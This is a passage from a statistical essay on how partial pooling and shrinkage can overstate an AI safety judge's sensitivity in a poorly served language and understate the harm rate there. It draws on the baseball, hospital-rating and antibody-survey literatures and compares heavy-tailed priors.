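Partial pooling moves the domains with the fewest labels furthest towards the accuracy of the rest, which is reasonable if a domain's number of labels is unrelated to the judge's accuracy there. For AI judges the two may well be related. A language with little text online gives a judge little to learn from, and it may also have fewer speakers whom an evaluator can hire as annotators. A new slang term is unfamiliar to the judge and also to most of the people who could label it. If the two are related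 in this way, the domains that pooling moves furthest tend to be those where the judge is worst. Zhou and colleagues found that judges score more leniently in languages with less web text, which supports the claim that judges are less accurate in these languages. It is plausible that these languages also get fewer calibration labels, but that would depend on how each evaluation recruits its annotators.

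### When the failing domain helps to set the average

So far μ and τ have described only the nine working domains. An analyst who does not know that the tenth is failing would normally estimate them from all ten, and including the failing domain weakens the shrinkage of its own estimate. The average log-odds drops to 1.89, and the standard deviation rises to about 1. With those values, w is 0.68 and the tenth domain's estimated sensitivity is 0.51 instead of 0.81, with an interval of about 0.25 to 0.76.

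This is an improvement because the interval now contains the true sensitivity, but the estimate is still 21 points too high, and the estimates for the other nine domains become less precise. For a working domain where the judge caught nine of ten harmful responses, the same approximation as before gives a sensitivity interval of 0.53 to 0.99 from that domain's labels alone. Pooling with τ = 0.4 narrows the interval to 0.81 to 0.95. With τ = 1 it is 0.65 to 0.97, which loses more than half of that narrowing. A single value of τ has to describe both the close agreement among nine domains and the large gap to the tenth, and it describes neither well.

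The calculation is also optimistic because it takes τ from the true sensitivities, which the analyst never sees. Suppose instead that every domain has ten labelled harmful responses, and that the judge caught nine in each working domain and three in the failing one. The value of τ that fits these counts best is about 0.8, but a standard 95% likelihood interval runs from 0 to about 1.7. The failing domain's estimated sensitivity is 0.83 at the lower end, where all ten domains share one sensitivity, and 0.39 at the upper end. The data don't rule out either value, so the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about τ beforehand. A prior that favours small differences between domains, like the one Gelman and Carpenter used to get a usable interval for antibody tests, would push the estimated sensitivity towards 0.8.

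Adding more domains where the judge works would help to estimate τ but would make the tenth domain's problem worse. With 99 working domains and one failing one, the failing domain would hardly affect the average. The spread over all 100 would be about 0.5, and the failing domain's estimated sensitivity would be 0.76. The added domains would pull this estimate toward their own, even though nobody had learned anything new about the failing domain.

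### Lower total error, with no protection for any one domain

Statisticians have known since the 1960s that shrinkage can be badly wrong for a single group, but they use it because it usually reduces the total error across all groups. In 1961, James and Stein found an estimator with a lower expected total squared error than estimating each group from its own data, whatever the true values are. This result requires at least three groups with normally distributed errors of equal variance. The version that shrinks towards the groups' own average needs at least four.

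The James–Stein estimator sets the weight it gives to the average by comparing the scatter of the groups' raw estimates with the scatter that chance alone would produce. If the two are similar, it moves every group's estimate almost all the way to the average, but if the raw estimates are much more scattered, it moves them very little.

Efron and Morris tried this on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season. They used each player's average over the rest of the season as the truth. The estimator kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale that makes the errors roughly equal), and the shrunken estimate was closer to the truth than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players.

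Roberto Clemente was one of the other three. Efron and Morris included him to test the method on an unusually good hitter. Clemente had hit .400, the estimator pulled him down to .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season. The shrunken figure was too low by about as much as the raw one had been too high, so shrinkage made his estimate only slightly worse. Some shrinkage was still justified, because luck had raised his early average. In the example, the failing domain's raw estimate has no such error to correct, so any shrinkage towards the average makes it less accurate.

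In theory a single group can fare much worse than Clemente did. Efron and Morris note that with k groups, one group's expected squared error can be as much as about k/4 times what it would have been without shrinkage. In their 18-player case the maximum was 4.6 times. (They also tested a version with a limit on how far any one estimate may move.)

Even this limit exists only because the James–Stein estimator takes its weight from the same data, so that an extreme group weakens the pull on itself. When the analyst fixes τ in advance, there is no limit. In *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009) derive the expected squared error of a shrunken estimate for a group with a given true value. With one quantity per group and many groups, their formula reduces to

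w²s² + (1 − w)²(θ − μ)².

The first term is the sampling error, which shrinkage reduces. The second is the squared bias, which grows without limit as the group's true value moves away from the average. For the failing domain, the two terms are 0.03 and 5.19. The unpooled estimate has an expected squared error of 0.48, so pooling makes the error 11 times as large. With ten harmful responses and τ = 0.4, pooling reduces a domain's expected error if the judge's true sensitivity there is above about 0.78 and increases it below that.

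The same formula gives the total over all ten domains. The figures below are expected squared errors on the log-odds scale, with ten labelled harmful responses per domain. They leave out the uncertainty in μ and τ.

| | Own labels only | Pooled, μ = 2.197 and τ = 0.4 | Pooled, μ = 1.89 and τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine working domains together | 10.0 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Failing domain | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
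| All ten | 10.5 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

Both kinds of pooling reduce the total error across domains but increase the error in the failing domain. An analyst who judged the method by its average performance would therefore choose pooling in both cases. With τ = 0.4, four-fifths of the remaining error is in the failing domain.

Whether pooling lowers the total squared error also depends on the scale. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0.90, so it gives great weight to the noise that pooling removes from the working domains. On the sensitivity scale, pooling with τ = 0.4 raises the total squared error from about 0.10 to 0.27, because the 51-point error in one domain outweighs the small gains in the others. This does not contradict James and Stein's result, which applies to normally distributed errors of equal variance and a weight estimated from the data. In any case, someone deciding whether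 a model is safe to release in a particular language needs an accurate estimate for that language, even if the total error is higher.

A simulation in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (Frazier and Nott, 2022), based on a 2009 example by Liu, Bayarri and Berger, shows a second way estimates for an outlying group can go wrong. Frazier and Nott generated 100 groups with ten observations each. They fixed one group's true effect at 10 and drew the others from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with normal random effects poorly estimated both the outlying group's effect and the standard deviation of its ten observations around their mean.

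The true internal spread was 0.5, so the mean of ten observations has a variance of only 0.025. If the model had been given that spread, the formula with τ = 1 would have moved the group's estimate only from 10 to about 9.8. But the model had to estimate a separate internal spread for every group. A large estimated spread in the outlying group makes its mean look unreliable, so a mean near 10 becomes compatible with a distribution centred on 0. Frazier and Nott report that the difficulty is greatest when there are few observations per group relative to the number of groups.

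The number of labels and the judge's sensitivity determine the sampling variance of its catches and misses, so there is no separate internal spread to estimate. The simulation therefore doesn't directly model the AI-judge case, where scarce labels alone are enough to cause strong shrinkage. It would be closer to Morandi's model for rubric scores, which estimates a residual spread.

### Small hospitals rated as average

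The closest real case comes from Hospital Compare, a website where Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, published hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. The model behind the ratings has the same form as the one for judges, with hospitals in place of domains and patients in place of labelled responses. Each hospital has an effect on the log-odds of dying within 30 days, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and the effects come from a single normal distribution.

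George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, analysed 377,615 heart-attack cases at 4,289 hospitals. Each hospital had between 1 and 2,782 cases, with a median of 79, and 15% of patients died. Under the Medicare model, the estimated effects of low-volume hospitals were all close to the national average. These hospitals had higher raw death rates than average, but the model attributed the excess to sicker patients.

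Researchers had long known that heart-attack patients tend to do worse at hospitals that treat few of them, even after adjustment for how ill they are. In *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) found that the Medicare model did not reproduce this pattern in data on 208,157 heart-attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. The model's predicted death rates for small-volume hospitals were significantly lower than the observed rates, and its predictions improved significantly once it included each hospital's volume.

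No single small hospital could have revealed the error, because eight patients and two deaths are compatible with almost any underlying rate, including the national average. But there were thousands of hospitals, so the predicted deaths at all the small ones could be added up and compared with the actual deaths. George and colleagues argue that the near-average ratings were a mistake, rather than a discovery or a harmless assumption, because the individual estimates added up to a total that the data contradicted.

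They then let the model's average vary with a hospital's volume. The data clearly rejected the original model, which is the special case where volume has no effect. They estimated that the odds of dying at a hospital with 10 heart-attack cases in three years were about 1.6 times the odds at a hospital with 1,000. When they also let the spread between hospitals depend on volume, they found that small hospitals differed from one another more than large ones did. The Medicare model had therefore shrunk small hospitals' estimates towards the wrong average and used too small a spread for them.

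George and colleagues blame the "illusion of safe shrinkage estimation", the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm. They accept that this belief can hold in certain stylised settings, but not when a model shrinks estimates towards an average that is wrong for the groups concerned.

There were good reasons to use the Medicare model. A hospital that treats five patients and loses none has a raw death rate of zero, but nobody should choose it on that basis. In *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, a study of 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals, raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%, and a similar model narrowed the range to between 6.3% and 12.2%. The study treats the variation removed as statistical noise. This is fair when the smallest hospital has 107 patients, but more than half of the American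 hospitals had fewer.

The people behind the Medicare model didn't deny that small hospitals do worse, either. Harlan Krumholz, who proposed the model with colleagues in 2006, also co-wrote a study of hospital volume with Ross, Normand and others. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (2010) examined 734,972 heart attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals and found lower mortality where volume was higher. The disagreement was about whether a hospital's rating should use that fact. If it does, a small hospital with excellent care gets a worse estimate because other small hospitals do badly. Even Silber and colleagues warn that results from a model that includes hospital characteristics need to be reported with care.

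Statistical opinion moved partly towards the critics. Glance (2020) recounts in *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* that the agency that runs Medicare and a committee of presidents of statistical societies commissioned a white paper on the subject. The white paper cited Silber's work and recommended that developers of such ratings consider shrinking estimates for different kinds of hospital towards different averages.

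An evaluator could do the same for an AI judge by letting the average sensitivity depend on, for example, how much web text each language has. This would help if the judge's performance declines steadily as text becomes scarcer, as Zhou and colleagues' leniency scores did. It would help less with a failure like the larger Qwen3Guard's in Arabic, which wasn't part of a gradual decline. The check that exposed the problem with the hospital ratings is also harder to repeat. Medicare could combine results from thousands of small hospitals, but an evaluation with one failing domain and ten harmful responses has no other failing domains to combine them with.

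## How an overstated sensitivity becomes an understated harm rate

Evaluators use the judge's sensitivity to estimate how much harm it missed, so if they overstate the sensitivity, they add back too little. In the example, the partial-pooling estimate of sensitivity in the tenth domain was 0.81, but the true value was 0.30. Suppose that 10% of the responses in that domain are harmful and that the judge's specificity there is 0.98, as in the other nine. To isolate the effect of sensitivity, suppose also that the evaluator knows the specificity exactly.

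### The corrected rate in the failing domain

Of 10,000 responses in this domain, 1,000 are harmful and the judge flags 300 of them. It also flags 180 of the 9,000 safe responses, which brings the flag rate to 4.8%. With the true sensitivity, the correction gives (0.048 − 0.02) / 0.28 = 10%, which is right. With the pooled sensitivity (0.807 before rounding) it gives

(0.048 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.807 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.028 / 0.787 = 3.6%.

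The evaluator would report about 360 harmful responses instead of 1,000. The raw flag rate was also too low, but it was closer to the truth than the corrected figure. Subtracting the expected false alarms lowers the rate from 4.8% to 2.8%. Dividing by the true J of 0.28 would then multiply the rate by 3.6, but dividing by 0.787 multiplies it by only 1.3, which is too little to offset the subtraction.

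The table compares three ways of estimating the sensitivity from the same ten labelled harmful responses. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the sensitivity alone.

| Source of the sensitivity estimate | Estimated sensitivity | Corrected harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The domain's own labels | 0.30 | 10% | 4.8% to 32% |
| Pooling, with average and spread from the nine working domains | 0.81 | 3.6% | 3.2% to 4.2% |
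| Pooling, with average and spread from all ten domains | 0.51 | 5.7% | 3.8% to 12% |

An evaluator might well prefer the second row because the interval from the domain's own labels is so wide, but the second row only looks precise and excludes the true rate. If the developer had decided to release the model only where harm was below 5%, the second row would appear to be strong evidence that this domain qualified.

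More calibration labels bring the corrected rate closer to the true 10%, but as slowly as they improved the sensitivity estimate. Under the settings of the second row, the corrected rate is 6.3% with 100 labelled harmful responses and 8.2% with 300. Even with 300, the interval of 7.1% to 9.7% excludes the true rate.

### The size of the error

The general result takes two lines of algebra. Let Se′, Sp′ and J′ be the values that the evaluator uses in the correction, and Se, Sp and J the true ones. The flag rate depends on the true values, so p = πJ + 1 − Sp. Putting this into the correction gives

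reported harm rate = (πJ + Sp′ − Sp) / J′.

If the specificity is right, the last two terms in the brackets cancel and the reported rate is the true rate times J/J′. In the example, this factor is 0.28 / 0.787 = 0.36.

The factor doesn't depend on the harm rate. A true rate of 2% in this domain would be reported as 0.7%, and 40% as 14%. An evaluator tracking the domain over time would therefore see the reported rate halve when the true rate halves, as long as the judge and its estimated accuracy stay the same. But comparisons with other domains would be wrong. For example, a working domain with 4% harm would appear worse than the failing domain with 10%. If J is 0, the reported harm rate is zero, however much harm there is.

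Fiedler derives the same formula, with "correct" in place of "harmful", for scores corrected with error rates from another model's answers, and one of his results is a real example of the error. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.99 on one model's answers and 0.75 on the other's, with similar specificities. When Fiedler corrected the second model's score with the first model's error rates, he got an estimated accuracy of 24%, with a 95% interval of 0 to 44%. The true accuracy was 77%, and the judge's uncorrected figure was 70%. The formula predicts an estimate of 31%, so the borrowed error rates account for most of the mistake. Partial pooling borrows error rates only in part, but the arithmetic after that step is the same.

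A similar case in medicine comes from antibody surveys in Kenya. Bottomley, Otiende and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying previous SARS-CoV-2 infection through mixture modelling of antibody levels*, compared two ways of estimating how many people had already had the coronavirus. The standard method counted people above a threshold antibody level and corrected the count with a sensitivity of 93%, measured on people who had tested positive by PCR. The alternative needed no outside figure for sensitivity, because it modelled the antibody levels in each survey as a mixture of infected and uninfected groups and estimated the size of each. On average, the threshold's sensitivity was only 65% by this method, and the estimates of past infection were 1.44 times as high as the standard ones. Given the test's measured specificity of 99%, the error formula predicts a ratio of 0.917 / 0.64 = 1.43.

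That agreement supports the formula rather than the figure of 65%, which is an estimate because nobody knew which of the people surveyed had really been infected. Bottomley and colleagues suggest that the people with positive PCR tests had higher antibody levels because more of them had had symptoms and they gave blood soon after infection.

### When the error changes sign

Subtracting the true rate from the reported one separates the effects of sensitivity and specificity:

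error = [ (1 − π)(Sp′ − Sp) − π(Se′ − Se) ] / J′.

Overstating the sensitivity lowers the reported harm rate, and overstating the specificity raises it. When harm is rare, an error in specificity has a much larger effect than an equal error in sensitivity, because specificity applies to the safe responses, which are the majority. At a harm rate of 10%, overstating the specificity by one percentage point cancels the effect of overstating the sensitivity by nine.

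So far the judge has missed harm in the tenth domain but raised no more false alarms there than elsewhere. The next table varies the true specificity in that domain, keeping the true sensitivity at 0.30 and the true harm rate at 10%. The evaluator uses a sensitivity of 0.807 and a specificity of 0.98 throughout.

| True specificity in the failing domain | Flag rate | Reported harm rate |
|---|---|---|
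| 1.00 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.98 | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.924 | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 0.90 | 12.0% | 12.7% |

When the true specificity is below 0.98, the evaluator subtracts too few false alarms and counts the rest as harm. At a specificity of about 0.924, this error cancels the one from the overstated sensitivity, and the reported rate is correct. Below that, the reported rate is too high, even though the judge still misses 70% of the harm. Pooling therefore understates the harm rate when the judge's main fault is missing harm, but can overstate it when the judge also raises enough false alarms.

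The top row describes a judge that has become more lenient with all responses. It misses more harm and raises fewer false alarms, so the evaluator corrects for too few misses and subtracts too many false alarms. Both errors lower the reported rate. Zhou and colleagues found this general leniency in languages with less web text. If the true harm rate were 5% instead of 10%, the same judge would produce a negative corrected rate, which might alert the evaluator to the problem.

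The larger Qwen3Guard's results on hate speech also point towards understatement. Its sensitivity was far lower in Arabic and romanised Hindi than in English, but its specificity, calculated from sensitivity and J, was 0.71 in Arabic and 0.80 in romanised Hindi, compared with 0.74 in English. If the true harm rate was 10%, an evaluator who used the English figures for either language would underestimate it. In Arabic, the estimate would instead be too high if the true rate was below about 5%, because the three-point drop in specificity would then outweigh the 54-point drop in sensitivity. The harmless test cases were deliberately hard, however, so specificity on ordinary responses could differ.

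Combining different populations can also produce estimates that are too high. When Bottomley and colleagues fitted their mixture model to data from blood donors across Kenya, they estimated that 44.3% had previously been infected, compared with an average of 18.9% when they analysed each region separately. Antibody levels in uninfected people differed between regions, and the combined model misclassified some of that variation as infection.

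### Why more unlabelled responses do not help

An evaluator who doubts the 3.6% estimate might have the judge label many more responses. This would make the flag rate more precise, but the evaluator still couldn't tell from it whether the judge catches most of a small amount of harm or misses most of a large amount. With a specificity of 0.98, a flag rate of 4.8% fits a harm rate of 3.6% with a sensitivity of 0.81, a harm rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 0.30, or a harm rate of 20% with a sensitivity of 0.16. It fits any harm rate from 2.9%, where the judge catches all the harm, up to 100%.

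In statistical terms, the data do not identify the harm rate, meaning that no amount of data of this kind would determine it. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995), in *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that a single test has three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), but the share of positive results is only one number. The remaining information has to come from outside the data, either as fixed values or as a prior.

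For example, a stool examination found the parasite *Strongyloides* in 24.7% of 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983. Experts thought that the examination detected between 5% and 45% of infections and rarely gave a false positive. Given those ranges, the 95% interval for the share of refugees infected ran from 41% to 98%. Testing ten times as many refugees would have narrowed the interval very little, because most of its width came from uncertainty about the examination's sensitivity.

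In the failing domain, the outside information comes from pooling and is wrong. With 1,000 judged responses, the 95% interval for the harm rate is roughly 2% to 5%. With 10,000 it is about 2.9% to 4.3%, and with unlimited responses it settles at 3.2% to 4.2%. More responses narrow the interval, but around a value about a third of the true harm rate.

A full Bayesian model, which estimates the harm rate and the judge's accuracy together, can't detect the conflict here, because a harm rate of 3.6% fully explains the flag rate. With a uniform prior on the harm rate, as Gelman and Carpenter use for infections, unlimited judge labels would lower the estimated sensitivity by less than half a percentage point. They could lower it further only if the analyst assumed something about the harm rate. An analyst with good reason to expect about 10% harm could infer from the flag rate that the judge was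 missing most of it. But if the analyst expected about 2%, based on the other domains, the same flag rate would seem to confirm that the judge was working.

Joint models can introduce errors of their own. In *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues examine a survey of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne, of whom 77 tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The original analysis used Gelman and Carpenter's approach and partially pooled infection rates across groups such as age bands and postcodes. The estimated infection rate tended to fall as the statisticians added more ways of grouping people. The estimated specificity fell too, although the specificity data, 797 correct results out of 800, had not changed.

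Kuh and colleagues trace this partly to feedback between the two parts of the model. With weak priors, each added grouping changed the model's overall assumptions about the infection rate, which in turn changed the estimated specificity. A lower specificity estimate meant that more positives were counted as false, which lowered the estimated infection rate. In their simulations, the infection rate estimate did not drift this way when the specificity was fixed in advance, and the bias was greatest when the calibration sample was small. Accuracy estimates in a joint model can therefore move away from the labels that are supposed to determine them, which is a risk for an evaluator who pools harm rates as well as accuracy.

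A second judge would add information, but not enough to determine the harm rate. Joseph and colleagues point out that two tests produce only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Combining the stool examination with a blood test still left their interval for the infection rate at 52% to 91%. Their calculation also assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two AI judges that were both trained on little text in the same language.

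### The total across ten domains

The error is easier to overlook in the overall rate. Suppose the other nine domains each have a harm rate of 2%, all ten are the same size, and the corrections in the nine are exactly right. The true overall rate is then 2.8%, and the evaluator reports about 2.2%. The difference of 0.6 points amounts to 23% of all the harmful responses, but it may look like ordinary uncertainty.

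The failing domain accounts for 36% of the true harm but only 17% of the reported harm. This error would be hard to spot from the raw flag rates, which are 3.8% in each working domain and 4.8% in the failing one, even though the true harm rates differ by a factor of five.

The understatement also depends on the failing domain's share of responses. If that domain accounted for half of all responses, the true overall rate would be 6% and the reported rate 2.8%. An evaluation that weights every language equally can therefore give a poor estimate of the harm users encounter if most of them write in the language where the judge fails.

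### The antibody survey and the prior on the spread

Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis of the Santa Clara antibody survey shows how much the prior on the between-domain spread, τ, can matter. The survey team first estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of county residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. Critics objected that many of the 50 positives could have been false.

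*Seroprevalence and test characteristic meta-analysis* (Carpenter and Gelman, 2020) lists three earlier studies of sensitivity, which detected 78 of 85 known infections (92%), 27 of 37 (73%) and 25 of 35 (71%). The survey itself had no test results from people known to be infected, so its sensitivity had to come entirely from the distribution across studies, like the judge's sensitivity in a domain with no calibration labels.

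Gelman and Carpenter gave τ a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero), whose scale controls how large a spread the analyst considers plausible. With a scale of 1, the survey's sensitivity could lie anywhere from 7% to 100%, and the interval for the infection rate reached 16%. With a scale of 0.3, the sensitivity lay between 62% and 96%, and the infection-rate interval stopped at 2.1%. They changed the prior for specificity in the same way, but this mattered less for the upper limit. When Carpenter and Gelman used a scale of 0.01, which makes all the studies share practically the same accuracy, the interval for the infection rate was 0.7% to 1.9%.

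The middle estimate was 1.6% with either of the two larger scales, so the choice between them mainly affected the upper limit. In the failing domain, however, a tighter prior on τ lowers the estimated harm rate as well as the upper limit, because the domain's own labels conflict with the evidence from the other domains.

Gelman and Carpenter preferred the tighter prior because the weak one allowed for tests that they considered implausibly poor. The tighter prior's scale of 0.3 was also less strict than the survey team's own assumption that accuracy did not vary at all. Gelman and Carpenter argue that any other statistical method would have needed some similar constraint. Gelman had similarly written in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) that a narrower interval would require further assumptions about the accuracy of the tests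 in that particular survey.

Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, tested the results with a scale of 1 by making the prior for the average accuracy slightly stronger and weaker and recording how much each estimate moved. The check flagged the infection rate and the survey's own sensitivity as possibly dominated by the prior, but did not flag any of the sensitivities in the three studies that had data.

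The argument for a tight prior also applies to an AI judge if independent evidence shows that its sensitivity varies little across the kind of domain in question. For the larger Qwen3Guard, there is such evidence for some languages. The spread in its sensitivity across the nine better-served languages was 0.4, which is unremarkable under a prior with a scale of 0.3. Across all eleven languages, the spread was 1.19. The probability of a spread that large is less than one in 10,000 under a prior with a scale of 0.3, but about 23% with a scale of 1. An analyst who took the tighter prior from the antibody work would have almost ruled out the variation that Sabadin and colleagues measured.

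The weak prior was unattractive in Santa Clara because it allowed for a test that misses most infections. An analysis of AI judges has to allow for a similar failure, because the larger Qwen3Guard missed most of the hateful statements in Arabic and romanised Hindi. The wide interval that the weak prior produces would then accurately describe what the evaluator knows. Gelman and Carpenter warn that the analysis needs more information or further assumptions if the current experiment may have unusual measurement properties. Their warning applies from the start to an evaluation that adds a new script or a new kind of slang.

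Even for antibody tests, it is not always safe to assume a small spread. The fall from 93% to 65% in the Kenyan surveys is a shift of 1.9 on the log-odds scale, more than six times a spread of 0.3. The laboratory test was the same throughout, but the people tested differed. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. The measured sensitivity of one test rose by nearly 10 points when the analysis kept only people whose blood either clearly neutralised the virus or clearly did not. The French survey in *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies in France* calibrated its in-house tests on hospitalised patients, and the paper cautions that the survey may have underestimated mild infections even after correcting for imperfect sensitivity.

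The harmful responses labelled to calibrate an AI judge may be mostly blatant ones, because those are the easiest to find. The measured sensitivity will then be too high for the subtler harm in the rest of the data. If this happens in every domain, the sensitivity estimates will agree closely, and the small estimated τ will make pooling look safe even though every domain's estimated harm rate is too low.

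## Heavy-tailed random effects

Partial pooling overstates the failing domain's sensitivity because the normal distribution gives almost no probability to a domain where the judge performs that badly. With a mean of 2.197 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log-odds scale, the probability of a true sensitivity of 0.30 or lower is about one in 70 trillion. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would catch three or fewer of ten harmful responses in about one in 1,200 samples. Under this model, three catches out of ten are therefore far more likely to come from bad luck in the sample than from a failing judge, so the estimate moves towards the other domains.

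An analyst can instead assume a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives extreme values much more probability than the normal does. With the same centre and scale, a sensitivity of 0.30 or lower has a probability of about one in 1,200 under a Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and about one in 24 under a Cauchy distribution. Judge failure then becomes a serious alternative to chance as an explanation for a low observed sensitivity.

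### A cap on the pull

The earliest version of this safeguard kept the normal distribution but limited its effect. In the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1971, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayes estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the assumed mean. They proposed compromises between that estimate and the raw one, and extended the idea to the James–Stein estimator the following year. Their "limited translation" rule shrinks each estimate as usual, but by no more than a fixed amount.

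Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, restate the rule for raw estimates with a standard error of 1 and an assumed mean of 0. In the notation used here, x = (y − μ)/s is the raw estimate's distance from the average in standard errors, A = τ²/s², and k is the cap:

- if |x| ≤ k(A + 1), the estimate is x·A/(A + 1);
- if |x| > k(A + 1), the estimate is x − k for positive x and x + k for negative x.

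The first line is ordinary shrinkage, which moves the estimate by |x|/(A + 1). That movement equals k at the point where the second line starts to apply, so the rule is continuous.

In the failing domain, ordinary shrinkage moves the raw estimate by 3.3 standard errors. A cap of 0.68 standard errors, the value that Efron and Morris used for their baseball players, gives a sensitivity of 0.41 instead of 0.81. The corrected harm rate is then 7.2% instead of 3.6%. (The true rate is 10%.)

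The cap makes estimates somewhat less accurate in ordinary domains. Koenker and Gu simulated 1,000 normally distributed effects with as much true variation as sampling noise. Average squared error was 1.00 without shrinkage and 0.50 with the best linear shrinkage. It was 0.53 with a cap designed for 5% of effects coming from some unknown other distribution, and 0.69 with one designed for 40%. By their formulas, these caps (k) are about 0.99 and 0.39 standard errors, and the worst expected squared error for any single effect is 1 + k², or 1.98 and 1.15. Without a cap, that error has no limit. The looser cap therefore keeps 94% of the benefit of shrinkage while preventing the largest expected errors.

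The baseball data show a similar trade-off. Efron and Morris calculated that their cap kept 80% of the James–Stein estimator's improvement and reduced the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of his raw average. The cap raised Roberto Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, close to the .346 he later hit. But it made Thurman Munson's estimate worse, lowering it from .244 under full shrinkage to .218. Munson hit .178 in his first 45 times at bat and .316 afterwards, so his early average was mostly bad luck. With only 45 times at bat for each player, no rule could have distinguished Munson's bad luck from Clemente's exceptional ability.

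### How the tails determine the pull

The cap is a rule for point estimates and doesn't come with an interval. A heavy-tailed distribution limits the pull too, and gives a full posterior distribution, from which an analyst can take an interval. Tweedie's formula connects the two methods. It expresses the estimate under any random effects distribution as

estimate = y + s² × (slope of log m at y),

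where m(y) is the density of raw estimates that the model predicts across domains, including sampling noise. If m rises steeply towards the average at the point y, the pull is strong. If m is nearly flat there, the pull is weak.

The formula follows from differentiating m. Each true value θ contributes to m(y) its probability times the normal density of y around θ. Differentiating that density with respect to y multiplies it by (θ − y)/s². The slope of log m is therefore the posterior average of (θ − y)/s², and multiplying by s² and adding y gives the posterior average of θ.

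If m is normal, log m is a parabola with slope −(y − μ)/(τ² + s²), so the pull grows in proportion to the distance from μ, as in the shrinkage formula. If m has exponential tails, log m falls linearly there and the pull is constant, which is how Koenker and Gu obtain the cap. If m falls only as a power of the distance, log m flattens out and the pull fades.

Student's t has tails of this last kind. Its density at θ is proportional to

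[1 + (θ − μ)²/(ντ²)]^(−(ν + 1)/2).

The degrees of freedom, ν, set the weight of the tails. The distribution is the Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. The scale τ is no longer the standard deviation, which is τ√(ν/(ν − 2)) for ν above 2. With τ = 0.4 and ν = 4, the standard deviation is 0.57. The Cauchy has no finite standard deviation.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, describe an equivalent two-step model. Each domain first receives a weight g from a gamma distribution with mean 1, and its true value is then drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ²/g. A smaller g makes that distribution wider. A raw estimate far from the overall mean suggests that g is small, which weakens the pull toward the mean for that domain alone.

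The horseshoe distribution is also built from normals with different spreads. Bhadra and Polson (2026) use it in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* for surveys of many small areas. Each area's effect has variance τ²λ², where τ is common to all areas and λ is drawn separately for each area from the positive half of a Cauchy distribution. When τ equals the standard error, the weight on an area's own data has a U-shaped prior distribution with peaks at 0 and 1, hence the name. Under this prior, most areas are either almost fully pooled or almost fully separate.

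Far from the average, the pull under Student's t is approximately (ν + 1)s²/|y − μ|. Bhadra and Polson derive 2s²/|y − μ| for the horseshoe, the same as for the Cauchy. The next table gives the pull at several distances, calculated by numerical integration with the failing domain's sampling variance of 0.476 and a scale of 0.4. All values are on the log-odds scale.

| Distance of raw estimate from average | Pull, normal | Pull, t with ν = 4 | Pull, Cauchy |
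|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.14 | 0.66 |
| 3.04 (the failing domain) | 2.28 | 1.04 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 4.49 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

### The failing domain under heavier tails

The following estimates use the same labels, location and scale as before, and the harm-rate intervals again reflect uncertainty in the sensitivity alone.

| Random effects | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval | Corrected harm rate | 95% interval |
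|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.89 | 3.6% | 3.2% to 4.2% |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 5.3% | 3.4% to 16% |
| Cauchy | 0.39 | 0.13 to 0.74 | 7.7% | 3.9% to 25% |
| None (own labels only) | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 10% | 4.8% to 32% |

The horseshoe's estimates, 0.38 and 7.7%, are nearly the same as the Cauchy's. With exact binomial probabilities in place of the normal approximation, the sensitivity is 0.51 under the t and 0.36 under the Cauchy.

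Using t-distributed random effects improves the intervals more than the point estimates. The point estimate is still little more than half of the true harm rate, but the interval now includes 10%, so a developer who required harm below 5% could no longer present this domain as a clear pass.

The comparison with the normal is not yet fair, because the scale of 0.4 describes only the working domains. A normal distribution fitted to all ten domains estimated the failing domain's sensitivity at 0.51, slightly better than the t does here. The t has the advantage in the other nine, because heavy tails can accommodate one failing domain without losing most of the precision in the rest. For a working domain where the judge caught nine of ten harmful responses, the interval is 0.79 to 0.96 under the t and 0.75 to 0.97 under the Cauchy. The normal with a spread of 0.4 gave 0.81 to 0.95, and the one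 fitted to all ten domains gave 0.65 to 0.97.

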